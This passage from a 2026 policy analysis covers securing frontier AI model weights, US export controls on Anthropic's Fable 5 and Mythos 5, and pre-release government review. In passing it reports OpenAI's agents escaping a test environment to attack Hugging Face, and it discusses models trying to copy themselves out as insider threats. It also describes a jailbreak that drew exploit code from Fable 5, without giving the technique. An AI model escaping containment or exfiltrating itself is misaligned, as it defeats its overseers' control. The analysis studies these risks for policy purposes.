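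Vetting affects employees more directly than any other measure. The draft standard sorts staff into five levels, with checks ranging from basic background checks to interviews with the employee and their references. Staff at the top level are also closely monitored and restricted in the jobs they can take later. Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can keep out a determined state's agents, and think companies may need government help. But in *Security*, a talk to AI researchers and policymakers, Thiergart (2025) said US security clearances take too long for the industry, which also employs many foreigners it can't replace. She thought that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would make research prohibitively slow, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

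No one has a good measurement of how much the precautions slow research overall. Suppose they slow a developer by 10%. After a year, it is 1.2 months behind where it would have been. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, its model is then limited to tasks about 19% shorter than it could otherwise have managed. If a theft would make the company lose a six-month lead, the precautions make up for the delay only if they lower that year's chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points (1.2 / 6). A company might reasonably doubt that they would, but this calculation leaves out any harm that a thief does to other people.

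In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years. The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft standard, is a non-profit group of AI company staff, government specialists and data centre operators. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It also wants a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

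RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sounds more optimistic. It says proven technology is enough to build SL5 sites today, but these sites would only run finished models, on fixed software, with very limited connections and physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, so a government could have a few very secure sites long before a company could train and sell a frontier model at SL5. The draft standard also focuses on uses inside a company, particularly a developer close to automating its own research. In 2025, Thiergart considered it an open question whether companies could keep serving customers at SL5.

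### Where the developers stand

Developers say little about their defences, partly because details would help attackers. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. This was her impression from working with them, and nobody has verified it. She also said some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, which would not meet SL2.

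That month Anthropic announced a stricter standard for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 security controls, including a preliminary cap on outgoing data. Anthropic said the standard did not cover states that specifically targeted the company. Judging by Anthropic's own description, the standard corresponds roughly to SL3. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, recommended protection in line with SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. That is a target for a future model and does not describe the company's current defences.

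The evidence for 2026 is mostly indirect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a brief overview of the field by multipliercg, reports that company security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow development. OpenAI's delay in noticing its agents' attack on Hugging Face is more worrying, because a company that is slow to notice an attack of that size might also miss a gradual theft. But the agents broke out of a test environment, and the systems that store weights may be much better guarded. Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to copy themselves out as insider threats, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for this threat.

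### The public record of theft

In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating online. In early 2024, a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both developers had given the weights to people outside the company, so neither leak required a break-in.

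Other cases exposed material that a rival could learn from but could not use to run Gemini or Claude, because it did not include the weights. In January 2026, according to PixelMind AI, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage. Thiergart had earlier cited the case, saying that an engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design. Source code for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, also leaked at the end of March.

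The shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that the defences work. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A careful thief who ran a stolen model privately would also give the developer no reason to investigate.

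There is also some evidence against a large hidden theft. The American accusations against Chinese developers described in the previous section are of distillation, not of publishing stolen weights. An American developer could check for stolen weights by comparing a published Chinese model with its own. An intelligence agency could still hold a secret copy. Khanna wrote to companies asking for every known attempt, and any answers they give could improve the record.

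### Making security a legal duty

A company has its own reasons to guard its weights, but the public would bear much of the harm if a terrorist group stole them. A company that slows its research to improve security also falls behind competitors that don't. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that one developer's precautions have much less social value if the rest of the field does not adopt them. These are good reasons to require such security by law, although an American rule would still put American companies at a disadvantage to their Chinese rivals.

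Existing laws require little security for model weights. Lohn describes the security requirements in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as generic and abstract. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, without setting a minimum standard. Developers must also report incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could quietly use a stolen model for years without triggering that duty. Lohn found few federal bills that would require these companies to take security measures, and even fewer laws that do.

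The European Union goes further and requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the buildings and machines that hold them, under Article 55 of its AI Act. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but developers that sign a voluntary code, published by the European Commission in July 2025, agree to state which kinds of attacker their defences should stop. They also agree to report a theft of weights within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

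Lohn wants Congress to pass a more specific federal rule. He points out that SB 53 covers only companies with large computing budgets and revenue of at least $500 million, which can afford good security. If Congress doesn't act, he suggests following the example of pipelines and railways, whose security regulator issued binding cyber directives under both Biden and Trump. CISA has the corresponding role for information technology and might be able to order AI companies to take security measures, or at least to report breaches. But its legal power to do so is uncertain, and layoffs, leadership changes and government shutdowns have weakened the agency.

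The technical standard would probably come through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. NIST (2026) scheduled talks at a July workshop on an SL3 standard from RAND, the draft SL5 standard and a framework from CAISI. That month, NIST also published its own first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new standards. It analyses threats and gaps in current protection and makes basic recommendations. NIST guidance does not bind private companies unless a law or contract refers to it. It could still influence construction now under way, which matters because shielded rooms and separate networks are much harder to add afterwards.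 Operators are building at an unprecedented rate, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

Someone also has to test whether the measures work. Under the draft SL5 standard, a company's own security chief or site manager certifies its buildings, which may be acceptable for a voluntary standard but is too weak for a legal duty. An auditor can confirm that a company has an insider threat programme, but only an attempted theft shows whether the programme would stop anyone. RAND's SL3 already includes test attacks by an elite outside team with access to the company's designs and code. The regulator could choose the team and receive its full report. The public would learn only whether the company had passed, because the details would help thieves.

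At the higher security levels, companies would need state help. Lohn recommends that the NSA warn companies about particular attackers and learn from the attacks the companies detect. Thiergart and colleagues mention stronger government encryption equipment and trusted chip factories, which private companies can generally use only when they work for the government. Intelligence agencies could also test the defences, although a company might hesitate to show them its most valuable systems. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest cheaper power and exemptions from building rules for companies that reach SL4 or SL5. Lohn would make good security a condition of public support, so that taxpayers do not help pay for a model that China then steals.

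The case for a binding requirement is strongest at about SL3. The experts broadly agree on what SL3 involves, companies can adopt many of the measures quickly, and it is aimed at the criminals, terrorists and insiders who could do serious damage with a single copy. Requiring SL5 for every commercial frontier model would probably end public access to them, and RAND's experts do not agree that it would keep out the most capable states. For models that can automate AI research, a government could instead require developers to prepare for SL5 now, by designing suitable sites and ordering suitable chips, and decide later whether to make them complete the move. Any such rule would have to cover the cloud companies that hold copies, and it should lapse for a model once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Guarding the original weights would still protect the developer's property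 after that, but a terrorist could download the equivalent.

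## Export controls on weights and on access to hosted models

Security duties make weights harder to take without permission, while export controls limit whom a developer may choose to give them to. The United States has applied export controls to frontier AI twice. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a general rule on weights, which no one enforced. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered one company to keep foreigners from using two of its hosted models. For almost three weeks, no customer anywhere could use the model that had been on general sale.

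### How the law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. He does this mainly through BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the rule on rented chips. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditor, explains that Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, requires licenses to export them and investigates violations, which can lead to civil or criminal penalties. Each item on the list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN.

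In export controls, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something else, such as the blueprints for a jet engine. A company that wants to export a listed item checks whether the rules require a license for that destination and customer. If they do, the company applies for one, and officials decide under a policy that may favour approval, refusal or neither.

Besides shipments out of the United States, the law covers "reexports" of American items from one foreign country to another and "in-country transfers" to someone else within the same foreign country. It also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An American company that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in California may therefore need the same license it would need to email them to India. US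 permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

American law also covers some things that foreigners make abroad with American technology or equipment. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* describes a recent case in which two German subsidiaries of Bosch made sensors and car software with the help of equipment based on American technology. Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would use these products, so it needed American licenses to supply them even though they were made in Germany. BIS fined it about $36 million.

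Most of these controls are published rules, but BIS can also send an individual company an "is-informed letter" telling it that a particular export now needs a license. This is much faster, because BIS does not have to define a whole class of products or wait for public comments. In 2022, it used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China weeks before it published the general rule.

### The 2025 rule on weights

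The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, the first export control on model weights. This covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a run of that size takes

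10²⁶ / (3 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 3.9 million chip-days

or about 39,000 chips for 100 days. That is a very high threshold. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 is right, the control would not have covered the model that OpenAI released seven months later.

Exporters needed a license to send the weights of models above the threshold to any country. The rule, reproduced as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), made a large exception for companies based in the United States or 18 favoured places, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights without applying for a license, and could also keep them in most other countries if the site met security requirements. BIS would normally refuse a license for companies based anywhere else, including India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27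 members. A Polish company therefore faced the same presumption of refusal as a Chinese one.

The security requirements resemble the defences in the previous section. The operator had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. Any connection fast enough to copy out the weights within six months could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed service, such as answering prompts. For a file the size of Mistral Large 4, this restriction would apply to any connection faster than about half a megabit a second.

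The rule applied broadly to foreign products. A French developer that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in France would have needed American permission to send the weights to a Polish company. If a customer based outside the favoured countries rented chips from a cloud company to train a model above the threshold, BIS treated this as a warning sign that the customer might take the weights abroad, and expected the cloud company to ask about this.

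Under the BIS control, foreign customers could still use hosted models, and companies from the favoured countries could give weights to their permanent foreign staff without a license. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the control did not cover open-weight models.

Open models also affected the control on closed ones. The training-compute threshold rose with the capability of the best open model, as measured by an average of widely used benchmarks. If someone published an open model as capable as one that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. A Chinese company could therefore have exempted American closed models from American export controls by publishing an equally capable model. This was reasonable, because there is little point in forbidding a company to export a model when its foreign customers can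 download an equally capable one.

The rule was never put into practice. Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it.

The repeal itself came a year and a half after the announcement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent the White House a final rule for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it by 13 March. On 12 May, GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that Commerce's promise not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. By summer, BIS planned to finish the repeal by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier. BIS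 missed that date and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026, as part of its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, after the control had been law for 22 months and never enforced.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like their 5.2 successors, they were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable to the public and gave Mythos, the less restricted version, to a small group of partners who used it to find and fix software flaws. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order under which AI companies could choose to work with the government on new models.

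Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, via News Times, 2026), he told the company to get a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees.

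The order still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

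Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to the company's chief compute officer. He cited "significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis carried by Mondaq, says the exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners, but only for Mythos. So for a few days a group of American organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the safer one.

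The government dropped the requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 remained restricted. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government cleared both models at once, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos had returned only for a set of American organisations, and that the company was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones.

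These accounts describe different restrictions. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, says that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and names both models, so neither needed an export license after 30 June. Anthropic still gave Mythos only to selected partners, but this was its own policy, which it had followed since the launch and was now coordinating with officials. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, it again limited the model to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

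The government still got concessions for lifting the order. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he lifted it after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security problems proactively and deal with them. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models. A company that has just had its main product switched off may find it hard to refuse such requests, even though no statute requires it to agree.

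### What the government was worried about

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, and the administration said little in public. InfoQ (2026) relays reports that Amazon's security team had told the White House about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It also quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general sale as soon as possible. This suggests that officials wanted the problem fixed more than they wanted a lasting ban.

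Anthropic's account makes the jailbreak sound minor. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, foreigners could get whatever the order denied them by using a Chinese company's model.

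Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had much to gain from the result. But it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and it reports that CAISI's researchers agreed its old and new safeguards were both extremely strong. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter wrongly flags more ordinary programming requests than the old one did, so honest users have regained access to Fable but face more interruptions.

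The argument is weaker for Mythos. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. Fable has the same abilities, restricted by safeguards, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Officials could reasonably have worried that Amazon's discovery was a first step towards one, though no public evidence shows that it was.

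Even then, an order about foreigners' access was an odd response to a jailbreak that American criminals could use just as well. The shutdown stopped them from using Fable too, but only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

Another reported motive fits the order better. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says no one in government raised the matter with it. If the report is true, cutting off access would have made sense as a short-term measure, though blocking only the accounts involved would have been just as effective.

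Hoefer also distinguishes two tests a government might use to decide when a model needs a license. Under the first, a model needs a license if it gives an adversary something it could not get elsewhere. Under the second, a model needs one if it has a dangerous ability, even if adversaries could get that ability elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule used a version of the first test, because its threshold rose with the best published model. Anthropic's defence of Fable relied on the same idea. The second test lets a government act sooner, and Hoefer thinks critics underrate it, since no one can take back an ability that has already spread. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous, so they could end up restricting almost all of them.

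### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the export control act allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

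The first difficulty is whether a hosted model is an item that these provisions cover. The Diffusion Rule had controlled weights, which are a file that someone can send abroad. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. According to the Mondaq analysis, Commerce had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology. Technology has to be needed for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter does not say which item that would be. (The regulatory definition of technology does mention "models", but it has done so since at least 1996.)

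It is even harder to show that using a model is an export. When a customer in Toronto uses Fable, the weights never move. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. These opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter, and companies have relied on them for years.

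The government might respond that the model's output is itself an export. If a model writes a working cyberattack for a foreign user, it has sent something dangerous abroad, and export rules already cover some hacking tools. But nearly everything Fable writes is harmless, so this argument would justify controlling certain answers much more easily than banning all foreign use.

Commerce had a stronger legal case for some of the people and places the order covered. Giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic access to unpublished weights or source code looks much more like an ordinary deemed export, and copying the weights to a foreign data centre looks like an ordinary export. A court could uphold those parts of the order and reject the rest. However, the 26 June letter dropped the restriction on Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos, even though they were among the few foreigners who might have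 been able to reach the weights.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). CM Trade Law (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. FDD Action endorses the bill as a way to close the chip-rental loophole (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

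Mayer Brown's lawyers see the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power. That is a fair point, especially as BIS supported the bill, but it is not conclusive. One chamber's vote in 2026 cannot determine what a 2018 law means, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. The bill would also leave the first difficulty in place, because it covers remote access only to items already subject to export law. Baker McKenzie explains that the bill would also require a finding that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

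The order also reaches further than the rule on military intelligence, which concerns particular countries. Mythos's hacking abilities make it plausible that Chinese or Russian spies would want it, but Lutnick used that risk to require licenses for Canadians, Japanese and everyone else. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this.

Four members of the House, two from each party, also asked about the procedure in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They noted that the section on emerging technologies requires consultation between agencies and public notice, and asked whether Commerce had met either requirement. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other models, including open-weight ones, in the same way, and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before sending the order.

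The first lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, an American company that had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. Its main claim, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), is that the government exceeded its powers under the export control act.

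The court does not appear to have ruled. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so a judge could well dismiss the case as moot unless Legion can show that the government is likely to do the same again. Legion was also limited in what it could argue, because the export control act exempts Commerce's decisions from the federal law under which people usually challenge an agency. That leaves plaintiffs mainly with constitutional claims or the claim Legion made, that the agency had no power to act at all.

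The order was probably unlawful as applied to ordinary foreign customers, but no court has ruled that it was. Another company that receives such a letter will have to decide within hours whether to comply. Most will, because the penalties for refusing a lawful order include prison, while a shutdown can end in weeks.

### Controlling the file or controlling its use

| | Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Order to Anthropic, 2026 |
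|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above a computing threshold | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| What needed a license | Sending weights to most foreign companies | Sending the models abroad or letting any foreign person use them |
| Foreign use of hosted models | Allowed | Forbidden without a license |
| Exempt groups | Companies based in 18 favoured places, and their permanent staff | None at first; from 26 June, some Mythos users and Anthropic's own staff |
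| Notice | Four months | None |
| Time in force | 22 months, never enforced | 18 days |

An export control on weights stops law-abiding companies from giving a complete model to someone abroad. It does not prevent distillation or independent training. Thieves will ignore it, but it can still reduce theft, mainly by letting the government require good security at any foreign site that stores weights.

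Unlike a control on weights, a control on access to hosted models can interrupt distillation and stop foreign hackers from using a model through its normal service. But it cannot affect a copy that a foreign government has already stolen.

Controls on weights burden fewer people than controls on access to hosted models. Few companies own the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those companies have lawyers who deal with export rules. Under the Diffusion Rule, they and their cloud hosts would have borne most of the work, along with companies in countries that BIS had left off its list. The June order affected what Anthropic called "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and it also affected people working on defence. InfoQ reports that Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. The partners who did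 such work lost their best tool for two weeks.

Business customers also had a compliance problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that a company's sales software or coding tools may call a model without an employee choosing it. An American company with one Canadian programmer could therefore give a foreigner access without noticing. The firm advised customers to trace every such connection, including any that use the restricted model only as a fallback.

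Anthropic went without Fable for 19 days, which was a large part of the model's commercial life because a leading model stays in first place only briefly. The order also came soon after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

A fixed computing threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027, far below the threshold. BIS could have lowered the threshold, but the rule provided only for automatic increases. Over time, the rule would probably have missed more and more of the models it was written to cover.

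Access controls fail because a provider sees an account, an address and a payment card, none of which proves nationality. The Chinese developers accused of distillation already used resellers to hide where their requests came from, so an order that only honest customers obey would have little effect on them. The only certain way to comply, which Anthropic chose, also shuts out Americans. Checking everyone's passport would make nationality easier to verify but reduce privacy, and resellers with American documents could still get through.

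Governments also need to act more urgently on weights than on hosted access. No one can recall copied weights, so it makes sense to require a license before they go abroad. A provider can cut off hosted access at any time, and although it cannot take back what a foreign user has already obtained, such as an exploit or answers to train on, the model itself does not spread. Officials therefore usually have time to warn a company and give it a few days to fix a fault. Only a clear and serious danger, such as a universal jailbreak of a model like Mythos, would justify switching off a hosted model without warning.

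If the United States wants a lasting control on access, it could borrow the better features of the Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS publish technical criteria under a temporary classification, known as 0Y521, so that every developer knows which abilities would subject a model to the control. The restriction could then apply to companies based in China, Russia and a few other countries, as the November rule on rented chips does for China. A provider can check where a business customer is headquartered much more easily than it can check each employee's citizenship. Congress would probably still have to give BIS this power.

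### The reaction abroad

The order came three days before the G7 leaders met in France. Europeans had worried for some time that Washington had a "kill switch" that could cut them off from American technology. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, writes that the United States had in effect used it for the first time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, describes the Western allies as unsettled and expects the order to help those who want Europe to build its own technology.

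President Emmanuel Macron of France warned at a lunch on 17 June with Trump, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman that America could "turn off the switch" overnight. He said this would damage both the economies of European customers and the AI companies. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised similar concerns. Two days earlier, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal and proposed ways to give Europe more autonomy.

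It is unclear whether the administration meant to send allies a message. The order treated France the same as China, and it lasted less than three weeks. But allies were alarmed partly because their status had given them no protection. Under the Diffusion Rule, France would have been a favoured country and its citizens could have gone on using hosted models.

The episode also worked against the administration's own trade policy. According to Miller & Chevalier, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American chips, models and software together to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. A hospital or bank that builds its systems on a hosted model needs assurance that the model will remain available. If the seller's government can cut off access overnight without giving a reason, a somewhat weaker model that the customer can download becomes more attractive.

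At the end of 2026, Europeans had no good replacement for the best American models. Mistral Large 4 was far weaker, and a customer who chose Kimi K3.1 Pro so that Washington could not cut off its access would rely on Moonshot for the next version. Running either model at scale also takes many advanced chips, most of which are also subject to American export law. Restricting chip exports is much less abrupt than cutting off access to a model, though. The United States could block the sale of more chips to a French data centre, but the ones already installed would keep running.

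## Review before release and access in tiers

The order to Anthropic came three days after it released Fable 5. A government can instead review a model before release and let people use it in stages. Models that cross a threshold are tested, and the results help decide who gets which abilities and when. The weights stay with the developer and its hosts, so the developer can still withdraw an ability it released too soon.

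A threshold can be based on how much computation went into a model or on what the model can do. The EU's AI Act uses computation, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is well above that line, while Kimi K2.5, which is almost as capable, is below it. The European Commission can still designate a model below the line as posing a systemic risk if it notices the model.

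A capability test catches efficient models, but its result depends on the harness and on how many chips the tester uses. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended selecting developers for review instead of individual models, partly for this reason. Selecting developers also means officials don't have to argue over whether a slightly modified model is new.

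Even a good test can't find everything. If evaluators make n independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about

3 / n

After 10,000 failed attempts, that is 0.03%. A public model might receive a million hostile requests, of which 300 would succeed at that rate. Real attackers also try things the evaluators never thought of. This is a good reason to release a model in stages, because each new group of users tries more things while few people could misuse a weakness.

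### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

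The order also asked the agencies to design a voluntary process, which works as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They use the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.

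The government gets access to the model first, then selected organisations, then the public. The order sets no time limit for the selected organisations' stage. It also gives officials no power to refuse a release, so a developer could sell a model even after being told it is dangerous. The order explicitly rules out using this process to create a mandatory license.

In practice, few companies would decline to take part. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm analysis on Mondaq, suggests that participation may be close to compulsory, because a company that declines risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny from national security officials. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the export letter to Anthropic showed how severe that scrutiny could be.

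Companies had fought over the length of the preview. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a draft in May allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. If the length of the tasks that the best models can manage doubles every four months, the rate used earlier, it grows by about 8% in 14 days, 19% in 30 and 67% in 90. A 30-day preview delays release by less than 30 days if the developer would have spent some of that time on its own final tests. It hardly affects competition among companies that all wait equally long, but it helps a foreign rival that doesn't wait.

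### What the unpublished framework contains

Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August, presented it to a few large companies at the White House on 4 August, and decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the preview, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies review the model, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

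The framework excludes open-weight models, including American ones, and by its own terms does not restrict them after release. Officials told the companies that they might extend it to open models, Mitchell (2026) reported the next day in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

This exemption is odd because review before release matters most for weights that the developer is about to publish, which nobody can withdraw afterwards. For now it leaves out few of the most dangerous American releases, because the best American models are closed. That would change if an American company published the weights of a model near the frontier. Even without the exemption, a voluntary American process could not do much about Chinese models. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer, whose analysis of the export order appeared in the previous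 section, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

The final version also has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes real-world harm, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). This omission is harder to defend than the previous one, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three weeks before the meeting.

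### The accord of September

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection that each company promised: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives their reports.

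The accord covers training as well as release, so it applies to models the public never sees. But it gives officials no preview of models and no say over what a company may sell. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

The companies have since agreed on dates. After officials met them on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The board committees will aim to review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to check against, and the first board reviews can show little about whether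 the controls work.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring's lawyers point out that plaintiffs have already filed such suits, alleging that AI companies coordinated to slow development. If a law required the standards, the companies would have a much better defence.

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may propose further measures. Trump announced the task force, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), its members will examine how the government learns of breaches and hacks involving AI, and recommend ways to respond under existing law.

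### Who gets in first

Developers were releasing models in stages long before governments took an interest. OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually in 2019 because it worried about disinformation. The current programmes are mostly about hacking.

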